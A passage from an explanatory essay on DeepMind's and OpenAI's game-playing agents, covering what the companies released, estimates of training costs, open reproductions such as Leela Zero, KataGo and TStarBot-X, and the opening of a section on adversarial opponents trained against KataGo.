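The human data also seems to have affected how the finished agent played. AlphaStar's interface allowed it to select units anywhere on the map and to target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and attribute this to the human data. If they are right, AlphaStar left an advantage unused because people don't have it, which fits the goal "win the way a human would" better than "win". They cite a professional player's judgement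 as evidence but don't report a measurement.

The January 2019 version of AlphaStar had no single reward to compare with its behaviour. According to *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019), which relied on the details then public, each agent in its training league had a slightly different reward function, and some were rewarded for exploiting particular other agents.

The input z would make the published AlphaStar unusually easy to test. An experimenter could give it a build order that loses to the opponent's strategy, make sure that it has scouted the opponent, and see whether it abandons the plan, as it should if it had mainly learned to win rather than to follow z. For comparison, the experimenter could repeat the game without any z, which is how AlphaStar played on Battle.net. DeepMind trained separate agents to follow particular human strategies, but used them as opponents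 to measure how well the main agents coped with unfamiliar play. It doesn't seem to have published a test in which following z conflicted with winning. Anyone else running one would need AlphaStar's weights or the means to train a similar agent.

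## What did the companies release, and what did training cost?

DeepMind and OpenAI published papers on all four systems, but neither company seems to have released the weights of any network that played in the famous matches. Outsiders could read how the agents worked, study recorded games and, for short periods, play against two of them. But they could not choose a position and see what an agent would do in it, which is usually necessary to test its goals.

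| | AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | January 2016; October 2017 | Preprint December 2017; *Science* December 2018 | December 2019 | October 2019 |
| Pseudocode | None | December 2018 | None | October 2019 |
| Game records | Public matches; 50 self-play games in 2017; AlphaGo Zero's games with its paper | Example games in 2017, more in 2018 | Replays in 2019 | Replays in January and October 2019 |
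| Games against outsiders | Professionals only | None | Public Arena, 18–21 April 2019 | Anonymous ladder games, summer 2019 |
| Research interface to the game | Not needed | Not needed | None | August 2017 |
| Training code | None | None | None | Code for imitation agents only, 2023 |
| Original weights | None | None | None | None |

DeepMind came closest to an exception in 2023, when it released *AlphaStar Unplugged*, which includes code for training agents with AlphaStar's architecture on recorded human games. These agents play no new games during training, and they are not the ones that reached Grandmaster.

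### What outsiders could do with these releases

DeepMind (2017) offered AlphaGo Zero's games for download when it announced the program, and a researcher could search them and count the moves that gave up points while the program was ahead. But the game records contain only the moves played, without the network's probabilities for other moves or its predicted result, so a move that looks slack could be either a safe choice or a mistake. In December 2017 DeepMind also released an online teaching tool that gave AlphaGo's estimated winning chances in about 6,000 opening sequences. The tool did not cover the later part of the game, where conflicts between winning safely and winning by more points mostly arise.

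Playing against an agent gives an outsider more control. During OpenAI's four-day Arena, 39,356 people could try any strategy to find one that worked. But they controlled only their own side, and they couldn't return to an earlier moment and change one detail. Because OpenAI Five draws its actions at random, even a player who repeated every click would have had a different game. AlphaStar's opponents had less control. Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, let players on its European servers opt in to games against AlphaStar, but the games were anonymous, so players didn't know when they were facing it.

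DeepMind and Blizzard released a research interface for StarCraft II, along with a large set of human replays. The interface let others connect their own programs to the game, which was useful for training new agents but not for studying AlphaStar.

Others can rebuild a system from a paper if it gives enough detail. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the network and the training loop closely, but it omits the constant that balances exploration against value in the search, as *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), an essay by a software engineer, points out. The essay also lists other settings that depend on each other, such as the amount of random noise and the rate at which new games replace old ones. A page of University of Alberta course notes, *what we don't know*, makes a similar point about tuning, and its list of unknowns begins with the number and type of training machines.

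A researcher with the weights could have entered any position, compared the network's choice with and without the search, examined its internal activity, or trained an opponent against it. A reader asked in a public question-and-answer session in October 2017 whether DeepMind planned to open-source AlphaGo. David Silver, who led the project, replied that it was a "prohibitively intricate codebase". He also said that AlphaGo remained available inside DeepMind as a test-bed for new ideas, so the company's own researchers had access to the weights.

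Silver's reason is a fair one for withholding the training code, which had to coordinate a very large number of machines, but a much weaker one for withholding the weights. The larger AlphaGo Zero network has 40 blocks with two main layers each, and every such layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. The total is about 47 million weights, or less than 200 megabytes at four bytes each. Two days after DeepMind announced the program, Pascutto (2017) posted a reconstruction of the network's structure, *Zero performance*, to a mailing list for Go programmers. Pascutto had written strong chess and Go programs and could easily have supplied a tree search, but he didn't have the weights.

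### How much did AlphaGo Zero cost to train?

Without the weights, the only way to get such a network was to train one. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move, but Silver and colleagues do not say how many machines played them. The single machine they mention, with four TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own chips for neural networks), is what the finished program used in its matches. A machine that makes one move every 0.4 seconds makes 648,000 moves in three days, enough for only about 3,000 of the 4.9 million games. The four-TPU figure nevertheless spread widely, and *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, opens with it.

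Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) works backwards from the number of games. Assuming that the average game lasted 211 moves, the thinking time adds up to

4,900,000 games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 414 million seconds

Three days have 259,200 seconds, so about 1,595 machines must have been playing at once. Each machine had four TPUs, for a total of 6,380. Google rented out TPUs for $6.50 an hour each in March 2018, so using all 6,380 for 72 hours would have cost $2.99 million. The graphics chips (GPUs) that updated the weights added little to that cost.

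For the 40-day run of 29 million games, Dan Huang assumed that a network with twice as many layers needed twice as long for each move, or 0.8 seconds. The same calculation gives a cost of $35.4 million.

The assumption that every game occupied four TPUs is probably wrong. *AlphaGo Zero* treats the 0.4 seconds as time on one TPU and, assuming slightly longer games, estimates that the three-day run used about 2,000 TPUs. It says that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, confirmed this number.

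AlphaZero offers an independent check, because DeepMind did publish its hardware. Silver and colleagues report using 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play and generating 21 million Go games in 34 hours, at 0.2 seconds per move. If games averaged 211 moves, about 7,200 must have been in progress at any time. At four TPUs per game, DeepMind would have needed about 29,000 TPUs. If games averaged 150 moves, about 5,100 would have been in progress, or about one per TPU. If AlphaGo Zero also used one TPU per game, Dan Huang's estimates fall to about $750,000 for the three-day run and $8.8 million for the 40-day run.

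Another difficulty is that nobody outside Google could rent first-generation TPUs, which AlphaGo Zero's self-play probably ran on, as AlphaZero's did. The $6.50 rate was for an hour on a second-generation device with four chips. Google gave that device's peak speed as 180 trillion operations per second, against 92 trillion simpler operations for one first-generation chip. If peak speed is a fair basis for comparison, a rented device could have replaced about two of the older chips, and the 40-day run would have cost an outsider around $4.4 million. The estimate is rough because programs rarely reach peak speed and the two types of chip do different kinds of arithmetic.

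DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company and did not pay the rental price, which, as Dan Huang acknowledged, probably included a large profit margin. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put the cost of the hardware at $25 million. The article attaches this figure to four TPUs, but that would be over $6 million per chip, so Hassabis presumably meant the machines used for training. DeepMind could use them for other work afterwards.

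Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) deals with this by charging each training run only for its share of the hardware's useful life, which it takes to be two years. On that basis, 40 days on $25 million of hardware cost

$25 million × 40 / 730 ≈ $1.4 million

and three days cost about $100,000. Electricity, salaries and failed experiments come on top, and hardware that stands idle between runs raises the real cost further.

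Epoch AI calculates its own estimates from the number of operations in training and the average price of GPUs, assuming that developers achieve 35% of the chips' peak speed. The most expensive of its 124 systems is Minerva, a language model from 2022, at $3.27 million, so Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero must be lower. AlphaGo Zero still stands out as unusually expensive for 2017. In Epoch AI's trend for the largest systems, the cost of training rises from about $30,000 in late 2015 to $1 million in mid-2022. It warns that any single estimate could be several times too high or too low.

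The 40-day run may well have cost DeepMind only a few million dollars in computing. An outsider would probably have paid between $4 million and $9 million at list prices. Dan Huang's estimate of $35 million looks too high, though it was a reasonable reading of the paper at the time.

The cheaper runs are more relevant to anyone who only wanted a strong agent to study. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and 300,000 training steps, so its full run of 700,000 steps lasted a little over nine hours. On 5,000 TPUs that is about 47,000 TPU-hours, or $300,000 at the same rental price. DeepMind's 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo reports about 29 days of training on 50 GPUs for the policy and value networks together, which would cost only about $50,000 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. That excludes generating the self-play games used to train the value network, but DeepMind had avoided most of the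 expensive early learning by starting with human games.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Berner and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the time it beat OG. Rerun, a stronger second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch, used 150.

These figures cover only the GPUs that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the money spent on training. Another 30% went on GPUs that chose actions in the training games, 30% on CPUs that ran Dota 2, and 10% on overhead. AlphaGo Zero's training had no equivalent expense for running the game, since updating a Go board takes almost no computation.

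Rerun's cost in dollars is easier to estimate than OpenAI Five's. Each GPU handled 1,920 time steps per update, and the whole batch had about 983,000, so OpenAI must have used 512 GPUs for the updates. Running them from 18 May to 12 July 2019 would have taken about 676,000 GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, roughly Google's list price for the P100, a GPU that OpenAI had used earlier in the project, the updates would have cost $1.0 million. Updates were 30% of the total, so the whole run would have cost about $3.4 million. OpenAI Five used about five times as much computing, so it would have cost around $17 million.

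OpenAI rented its machines from Google, so rental prices are a better guide to its costs than to DeepMind's. But large customers get discounts, and Google charged about a third of the list price for machines it could reclaim at short notice. At that price, OpenAI Five would have cost around $6 million and Rerun a little over $1 million.

Much of the difference between the two agents comes from changes OpenAI made to the set-up while OpenAI Five was training. It made over twenty changes in ten months to alter the network, the inputs and the available actions, and to adapt the agent to new versions of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues note that they could not have started with Rerun, because the final set-up relied on lessons from the earlier work. An outsider repeating the project from the paper would have had to redo some of that work. If OpenAI had released its training code and its interface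 to the game, a comparable agent would have cost closer to what Rerun did.

The technology site bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that the league for the AlphaStar version that appeared in January 2019 ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent. At $8 an hour, Google's list price for a third-generation TPU device, that is about $43,000 for each agent that trained for all 14 days. For the version published in October, Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents on 32 third-generation TPUs each for 44 days. That is about 405,000 TPU-hours, or $3.2 million at the same price. The processors that ran StarCraft II would add to this cost.

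All but twelve of the almost 900 players in the AlphaStar league were frozen copies that did no more learning. Multiplying the cost of one agent by the number of players would therefore overstate the cost of training, putting it at over $240 million.

| Training run | Chip time | Assumed price | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGo, networks only | 35,000 GPU-hours | $1.50 | $50,000 |
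| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 115,000–460,000 TPU-hours | $6.50 | $0.75–3.0 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1.4–5.4 million TPU-hours | $6.50 | $8.8–35.4 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | 47,000 TPU-hours | $6.50 | $0.3 million |
| OpenAI Five | 3.5 million GPU-hours for updates | $1.50, plus the other 70% of costs | $17 million |
| Rerun | 0.68 million GPU-hours for updates | $1.50, plus the other 70% of costs | $3.4 million |
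| AlphaStar, October 2019 | 405,000 TPU-hours | $8.00 | $3.2 million, plus processors |

The lower figures for AlphaGo Zero assume one TPU per game, and the higher figures assume four. All the estimates use list prices and cover a single successful run, so they exclude the cost of failed experiments.

### Could a university have paid for this?

Most outside researchers could not afford to repeat the training. At the time, the US National Science Foundation's small grants in computer science paid up to $500,000 over three years, mainly for salaries. One AlphaZero run for chess would have used more than half of that, even if everything worked first time. Few safety research budgets were larger. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, gave the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley about $5.5 million over five years. That is roughly $1.1 million a year for the whole centre,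 about a third of the estimated cost of AlphaStar.

In *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?*, Weber (2019) put computing power first among the advantages DeepMind and OpenAI had over universities. Weber, who had promoted StarCraft as a challenge for AI researchers ten years earlier, credited DeepMind with improving the game interface and the supply of replays. But he concluded that academics who wanted to work on problems of this size would do best to join one of the companies, and that the others should look for smaller problems. He also complained that it was unclear how other researchers could test their own programs against AlphaStar. Only DeepMind had the agent, so more computing power would not have solved that problem.

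### Running a trained network is far cheaper

Pascutto's measurements on the AlphaGo Zero network show how different the two costs are. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a video-game graphics card that sold for about $700, the network evaluated 16,000 positions in 93 seconds. A search with 1,600 simulations therefore took 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. At that speed, and with 200 moves per game, the card would have needed about 1,700 years to play the 29 million training games. Pascutto doubted this result and asked the other members of the mailing list to find a mistake in it.

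He also noticed that the finished program would run perfectly well on a home computer. His measurements can be used to estimate how long various jobs would take on his card:

| Job on one graphics card | Time |
|---|---|
| Get the network's own move and evaluation for 1 million positions | 1.6 hours |
| Run the full search on 10,000 positions | 26 hours |
| Play one game of 200 moves | 31 minutes |
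| Update the weights 1,000 times on stored games | 4.5 hours |
| Play the 25,000 games of one training round | 1.5 years |
| Play all 29 million training games | 1,700 years |

Testing whether AlphaGo Zero prefers a safe win to a large one requires only its choices in a few thousand suitable positions. A student with the weights could have finished the computing over a weekend. Without them, the student would have needed either DeepMind's cooperation or several million dollars to train a replacement. Secrecy was therefore the barrier to experiments on a finished board-game agent, and cost mattered only because it kept outsiders from training their own.

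The compute needed to change a trained network's weights depends on whether the training requires new games. Training on existing games takes little, so a researcher could have trained new habits into AlphaGo Zero using a prepared set of positions and checked what else changed. Training on fresh self-play takes much more, even starting from a fully trained network, because a single card needs a year and a half to generate one round of games.

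Some experiments require training a new agent from scratch, such as the komi experiment or a comparison of OpenAI Five with an agent rewarded only for results. The original weights would have provided at most one side of the comparison. The main obstacle to these experiments was the cost of training, which depends on how strong the agent has to be. Members of Pascutto's mailing list suggested a smaller network and shorter searches, which he estimated would cut the work by a factor of 32. Training would still have taken more than 50 years on one graphics card, but a group of volunteers could share the work of training a weaker version, and cheaper open versions did follow.

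OpenAI Five would also have needed little computing power to run. Its network has 159 million weights and uses about two arithmetic operations per weight for each decision. With five heroes each making 7.5 decisions a second, that comes to around 12 billion operations a second. Pascutto's card could do about 11 trillion, so one card would have been enough for a match even if this rough estimate is several times too low.

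However, OpenAI Five's weights would have been little use without OpenAI's own software, which extracts the network's inputs from the game, and the scripts that play alongside the network. A researcher would also have needed an old copy of Dota 2, because the network learned on particular versions and Valve, the game's publisher, regularly changes the rules. OpenAI moved the agent to a new version only eight days before the match against OG and had to continue training it.

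Much of what researchers needed to work on AlphaStar was already public. They had had the StarCraft II interface since 2017, and DeepMind had said in January 2019 that its trained agent ran on a single desktop GPU. The October paper came with pseudocode and a detailed description of the network. If DeepMind had also released the weights and the code that loads them, a researcher with one good GPU could have started work on the published agent.

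## Who rebuilt these systems in the open, and how soon?

*Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper on 19 October 2017. Six days later, Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open version of the program that did not yet have a trained network. By May 2018, anyone with a good graphics card could download a Go program that had beaten top professionals. AlphaStar's first substantial open counterpart took about a year and played only one of the three races. OpenAI Five still has no open counterpart of similar standing.

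### Volunteers train Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

Pascutto had calculated that his graphics card would need about 1,700 years to play all of AlphaGo Zero's training games, so he divided the work among volunteers. Each volunteer ran a program that fetched the current network, played it against itself and sent the games to a central server, which used them to train the next network. More than 500 machines were usually connected. Even 500 cards like Pascutto's would have needed over three years to play all of DeepMind's games with the full-sized network, so Leela Zero began with a tiny network, released on 10 November 2017, and moved to larger ones as it improved. The last network, from February 2021, is the same size as the larger AlphaGo Zero network.

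Pascutto released Leela Zero's code under a free licence, and anyone could download each new network. The program copied DeepMind's design almost exactly, adding one input layer to mark whose turn it was. In April 2018 it finished third in an international tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou, China.

Gary Linscott, one of Stockfish's developers, adapted the code for chess and announced Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, about a month after DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) dates the first version to late 2017. Volunteers again supplied the games, some using free GPU time on Google Colab. After every few tens of thousands of games, the project trained a new network, which replaced the old one if it played better.

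Leela Chess Zero's progress is easy to follow because chess programs already had regular tournaments. In April 2018 it entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship and lost 25 of its 28 games. Its only win came when the opposing program crashed. It also beat its first human grandmaster that month, according to Tanksley and Wunsch. Two seasons later, it lost the championship final to Stockfish by 50.5 points to 49.5. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final by 53.5 to 46.5. Volunteers took about a year and a half to get this far, while DeepMind's training run took nine hours on 5,000 TPUs.

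Tanksley and Wunsch argue that a copy built from the published description confirms a result more strongly than rerunning the original code, because a hidden error or trick in the code cannot carry over. But an independent copy has different weights and may have learned different habits. Experiments on Leela Zero can show what this type of training tends to produce, which is usually what alignment researchers want to know, but they can't establish what AlphaGo Zero itself had learned.

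### Facebook pays for a superhuman Go program

Facebook's AI research laboratory built ELF OpenGo on its own hardware. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the release of the code and a trained network on 2 May 2018. Running on a single GPU, ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Facebook also announced a 200–0 win over Leela Zero, but later found that Leela Zero had been given too little time. It replayed the match, and ELF OpenGo won 198–2.

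The program eventually reached a 20–0 record against the four professionals. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the humans had no time limit and received extra money for winning. The program took up to 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, which is 50 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used per move in training. The results are good evidence that the complete program was superhuman in ordinary play, but they do not measure the strength of the network alone.

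Facebook had changed the code while training this first network, so nobody could reproduce it exactly. Facebook then trained another from scratch on 2,000 Nvidia V100 data-centre GPUs. The run took 16 days, or about 770,000 GPU-hours, and passed superhuman level after nine days. Tian and colleagues had to choose some settings that DeepMind had not published, including the constant that balances exploration against value in the search, which they set to 1.5.

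In February 2019 Facebook (2019) released the new network, the 20 million self-play games from its training and 1,500 intermediate networks. It acknowledged that most researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training, even with the code. But some training experiments now needed much less computing, because they could reuse the stored games and playing games takes most of the computing. At the speed Pascutto measured on his own card, repeating all 1.5 million of Facebook's weight updates would take about nine months, but a researcher could get useful results sooner from a smaller network or a shorter run.

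The intermediate networks are especially useful for studying goals. A researcher could give hundreds of them the same positions, with longer and shorter searches, to see whether the early ones focus on capturing stones, as AlphaGo Zero's did, and when in training that focus ends.

Other companies and programmers released Go programs in the same period. *Learning to Play* lists PhoenixGo, which the Chinese company Tencent released with a trained network. PhoenixGo had won the Fuzhou tournament in which Leela Zero came third.

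### How KataGo made training cheaper

David Wu released KataGo on 27 February 2019. He had trained it on machines belonging to his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a main run of 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, after which KataGo was stronger than Facebook's final network. The run used about 12,300 GPU-hours, while Facebook had used about 650,000 to reach the network it selected. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, roughly Google's list price for a V100, KataGo's run would have cost about $31,000 and Facebook's about $1.6 million.

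KataGo still learns from self-play and a tree search, starting from random moves. Wu's changes extract more information from each game. To measure their effects, he repeated the first two days or so of training with one component removed at a time:

| Component | Extra training time needed without it |
|---|---|
| Varying the length of the search | 37% |
| Forced exploration, removed from the training target | 25% |
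| Summaries of the whole board inside the network | 60% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 30% |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 65% |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimizations | 55% |

The first change addresses a conflict between the two things the network has to learn. It learns move probabilities best from long searches, which produce better targets. But each game gives it only one result for learning to predict the winner, so that prediction would benefit from more games with shorter searches. For most of the run, KataGo used 1,000 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 200 on the rest, and learned move probabilities only from the long searches. This averages 400 simulations per move, so the same computing power produces 2.5 times as many games as using 1,000 on every move, with only 37.5% fewer long searches.

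The second change helps KataGo discover unlikely moves. Random noise may suggest a good move that the network rates poorly, but the search often drops it after one discouraging look. KataGo therefore gives every move it has tried from the root at least

√(2 · P · N)

simulations, where P is the move's prior probability after the noise and N is the total number of simulations so far. With P = 0.02 and N = 900, the move gets at least six. Most such moves are bad, and AlphaGo Zero's method would teach the network to play them slightly more often because the search had visited them. KataGo subtracts the forced visits before training unless the move turned out well.

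KataGo learns more easily from a defeat because it is trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. Suppose Black loses because a group in one corner dies. A network trained only on the result needs many games to learn which part of the board mattered. KataGo's training data also records that White ended up owning the corner, so training directly corrects its misjudgment of that area. KataGo predicts the final score for a similar reason.

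The remaining changes are simpler. Most layers of a Go network combine information from neighbouring points, so Wu added layers that compute averages and maxima across the whole board. He also trained the network to predict the opponent's next move. Its Go-specific inputs include each group's number of liberties (the empty points next to it) and whether the opponent can capture it in a ladder, a long forced sequence that runs diagonally across the board.

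Wu claims to have used about 50 times less computation than ELF OpenGo and at least 10 times less than Leela Zero. Multiplying the effects of his six changes gives a factor of only 9.1. He suspects this is too low, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended, and he attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in software and hardware.

KataGo also started with a small network, as Leela Zero had. Wu estimates that the compute needed to run a network with b blocks and c channels is proportional to b · c². His first network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, and the last had 20 and 256, so by this estimate each evaluation took about 24 times less compute at the start. His two-day tests kept this schedule, so the factor of 9.1 doesn't include the compute it saved.

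The comparison with Facebook's ELF OpenGo is well supported. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of its games against ELF OpenGo in three 400-game matches, including two with equal thinking time. The comparison with Leela Zero is rougher because Leela Zero's early training had bugs, some of its games were no longer available, and it had sometimes learned from games played by Facebook's networks.

Wu released his code, trained networks and training data. He noted that several people had used the code to train agents from scratch to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU. A student could therefore run experiments that require training a new agent, such as the komi experiment described earlier, provided that amateur strength was enough.

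KataGo is a less faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero than Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo because it uses hand-made inputs and is trained to predict the score. Leela Zero would be a better choice than KataGo for testing whether training only on wins and losses leads a system to favor safe wins over large ones.

Volunteers later took over KataGo's training too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which reports attacks on KataGo, puts the training of its latest networks at over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 30 times Wu's original run. Leela Zero's server shut down in February 2021, and its website began directing visitors to KataGo and others.

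### AutoGo and the cost in 2026

In April 2026 Eric Jang, an AI researcher, reported a further reduction, to about 3,000 GPU-hours, with his program AutoGo. A $10,000 grant from the computing company Prime Intellect supported the work. AutoGo won 80 of 104 games (77%) against a recent KataGo network, which Jang describes in his *AutoGo* repository as KataGo's latest stable release.

Jang reported these figures himself and marks them as preliminary while he repeats the experiments. If the 104 games were independent, the true win rate is probably between about 68% and 84%, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. But results between Go programs also depend on how much search each side is allowed.

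AutoGo's 3,000 GPU-hours are harder to interpret. Jang compares them with 12,000 for KataGo, but that number covers only Wu's original run, not the much longer training behind the network AutoGo played against. He also labels AlphaGo Zero and KataGo as trained from scratch, but does not give AutoGo that label. If AutoGo learned partly from games played by existing programs, its total excludes some of the most compute-intensive work. AutoGo's GPUs were also several years newer than V100s and could do more in an hour.

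Jang gives AlphaGo Zero's total as 464,000 hours, but this agrees with Dan Huang's estimate for the three-day run alone. Huang's method gives about 5.4 million TPU-hours for the 40-day run, which produced the strongest version.

AutoGo may reduce the programming needed even more than the computing. Jang built it mainly to study the automation of AI research, and he has Claude, Anthropic's language model, run the experiments while he gives feedback. Facebook and Wu spent much of their effort writing fast, stable training programs. If language models can do much of that work, a small safety team could more easily build an agent for a particular experiment.

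### StarCraft II took longer

Researchers had been able to connect programs to StarCraft II through an interface since 2017, but the first agents trained with it reached novice level in small exercises and made no significant progress in the full game (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*).

A year after the AlphaStar paper, Tencent researchers released the code and weights of TStarBot-X, an agent that could beat very strong players. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained it on 144 V100 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores for 57 days. That is about 197,000 GPU-hours, 16 times as many as KataGo's first run. TStarBot-X plays only Zerg, on a single map, whereas AlphaStar plays all three races on four maps. It won 35 of 36 games against two Grandmaster players and two from Master, the league below.

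Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's league with enough computing power to generate games at about 1/73 of DeepMind's rate. The main agent got better, but within days it settled on one of two early attacks. The exploiters, which were supposed to find its weaknesses, produced little variety either. Several repeat runs ended the same way.

Han and colleagues trained separate starting agents on groups of human games that featured particular units or strategies, then used these agents as exploiters to add variety. They also gave a teacher program rules covering basic facts about the game, such as that Hydralisks are good against Mutalisks and that a player needs a certain building to produce them. Training pushed the main agent to follow these rules at critical moments. A third technique made each agent's progress steadier by keeping it close to the version of itself from about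 12 hours earlier.

These changes produced a strong agent but make it harder to study as an example of learned goals. If TStarBot-X builds Hydralisks, it may expect them to help it win, or it may only be following a rule that its designers taught it. A researcher would have to work out which explanation is right before drawing conclusions about AlphaStar.

Gwern Branwen's *'AlphaStar' directory* lists another StarCraft agent from 2020, SCC, alongside TStarBot-X. SCC is probably the Terran agent that Han and colleagues say beat professionals in an exhibition. They complain that many details of its methods were unclear.

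The Chinese AI company SenseTime followed with DI-star. Its developers created the public repository in July 2021 under a permissive licence, according to the open software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, and advertise "grand-master agents" there. SenseTime says DI-star matched top professionals in several games after five weeks of training, but the champion player it quotes in support worked for the company. *mini-AlphaStar*, a much smaller open version from 2021, also came with a trained model. Its developers recommend a server with one GPU but warn that training is still expensive.

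DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) provides a standard set of human StarCraft games and tools for training agents on them. Its best agents won 90% of their games against an earlier AlphaStar agent trained only by imitation. Because these agents learn only from recordings, other researchers can train them without running thousands of copies of StarCraft. But the agents never go through the self-play league in which AlphaStar might have acquired goals of its own.

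### Why the video games were harder to copy

AlphaZero's search needs to try a move, compute its exact result and go back, all with very little computation. A StarCraft or Dota 2 program cannot do this so easily, because part of the map is hidden and the game engine is far slower than a program that updates a Go board. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no search to supply better moves to copy. OpenAI Five learned from a shaped reward for events during play as well as for winning. AlphaStar first imitated human games, then learned mainly from wins and losses. Both signals are noisier than search results, so training takes many more games. AlphaStar's training ran about 192,000 matches at once, according to Han and colleagues, and TStarBot-X's ran 6,720. KataGo's first run needed only 4.2 million games in total.

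StarCraft agents also depended on human games, which researchers needed Blizzard to supply. DeepMind (2017) announced that Blizzard would release hundreds of thousands of anonymous recordings. Tencent used 309,571 of them, all between two Zerg players, from seven versions of the game. When Han and colleagues trained their agent on all the games equally, it beat the game's built-in Elite opponent 68% of the time. Sampling some games more often than others raised this to 90%.

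Nobody owns Go or chess, so volunteers could run a small free program and programmers could test their work anywhere. Blizzard controls both StarCraft II and Battle.net, the service where AlphaStar earned its Grandmaster ranking. Han and colleagues could not enter their agent there without Blizzard's permission, so they invited four players to test it and did not claim an official rank.

OpenAI Five learned from scratch, so rebuilding it would take no human data, but it would take a great deal of computing and engineering. Han and colleagues put OpenAI's training set-up at 1,536 GPUs and 172,800 processor cores, more than three times as many cores as AlphaStar used. A copy would also need replacements for OpenAI's unreleased interface and scripts. Outsiders could start from DotaService, an open tool published by the programmer Tim Zaman that lets other programs play Dota 2. But no open Dota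 2 agent seems to have become a common subject of research the way KataGo and Leela Chess Zero have.

### What a researcher with one GPU could download

| Date | Go and chess | StarCraft II and Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Leela Zero's code and its first, still weak networks | The StarCraft II interface and human games, but no strong agent |
| End of 2018 | ELF OpenGo, already superhuman; PhoenixGo; Leela Chess Zero, close to the best chess programs | Much the same |
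| End of 2019 | KataGo; ELF OpenGo's 1,500 intermediate networks and 20 million games; a stronger Leela Chess Zero | AlphaStar's pseudocode and game recordings; OpenAI Five's game recordings |
| End of 2021 | Stronger versions of KataGo and Leela Chess Zero | TStarBot-X, DI-star and *mini-AlphaStar* |
| October 2026 | Current KataGo and Leela Chess Zero networks, and AutoGo's code | The same StarCraft agents, plus the tools from *AlphaStar Unplugged* |

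A superhuman Go program with public weights became available in May 2018, less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. From then on, a student could have run experiments that required a strong agent's weights, which DeepMind had not released. Current board-game programs are stronger and still easy to run. KataGo's largest networks are under a gigabyte, and recent Leela Chess Zero networks reportedly play at grandmaster level with a single network evaluation per move.

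## Did superhuman play hold up against opponents who looked for weaknesses?

In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open Go program of its time, even though human beginners can beat that opponent. Nobody outside the companies could run a similar test on AlphaGo, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, but human players had beaten each of them at least once by 2019.

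### Early signs of weakness

Lee Sedol won the fourth of his five games against AlphaGo after playing an unexpected move in the centre of the board, move 78. Demis Hassabis wrote afterwards that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, and that its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate dropped sharply only around move 87, so AlphaGo had misjudged the position for several moves despite its search. One game isn't enough to establish whether the mistake was repeatable, and nobody outside DeepMind could rerun the program from that position to check.

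In a live game in January 2019, MaNa beat AlphaStar by repeatedly flying a few units to AlphaStar's base and withdrawing them. AlphaStar kept bringing its army home, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger one. DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days, so the mistake may have come from too little training.

OpenAI's public Arena was a larger test. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games in total, so 13 were repeat wins. If one team won most of those 13, it may have found a reliable weakness, but luck is a better explanation if several teams shared them.

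DeepMind also looked for weaknesses itself, using the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. But it doesn't seem to have published the obvious follow-up of freezing the finished agent and training a new exploiter against it.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, looked for weaknesses in simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games by self-play. They froze one agent, the victim, and trained another, called an adversarial policy or adversary, to beat it. An adversary need not be good at the game in general. Theirs won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Further training protected a victim against a particular adversary, but repeating the method produced a new one that beat it. These robots played below human level, though, so much stronger agents might not have such weaknesses.

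### Training an opponent against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo against an adversary that looked for its weaknesses. They allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to use its weights directly. KataGo stayed the same, and the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

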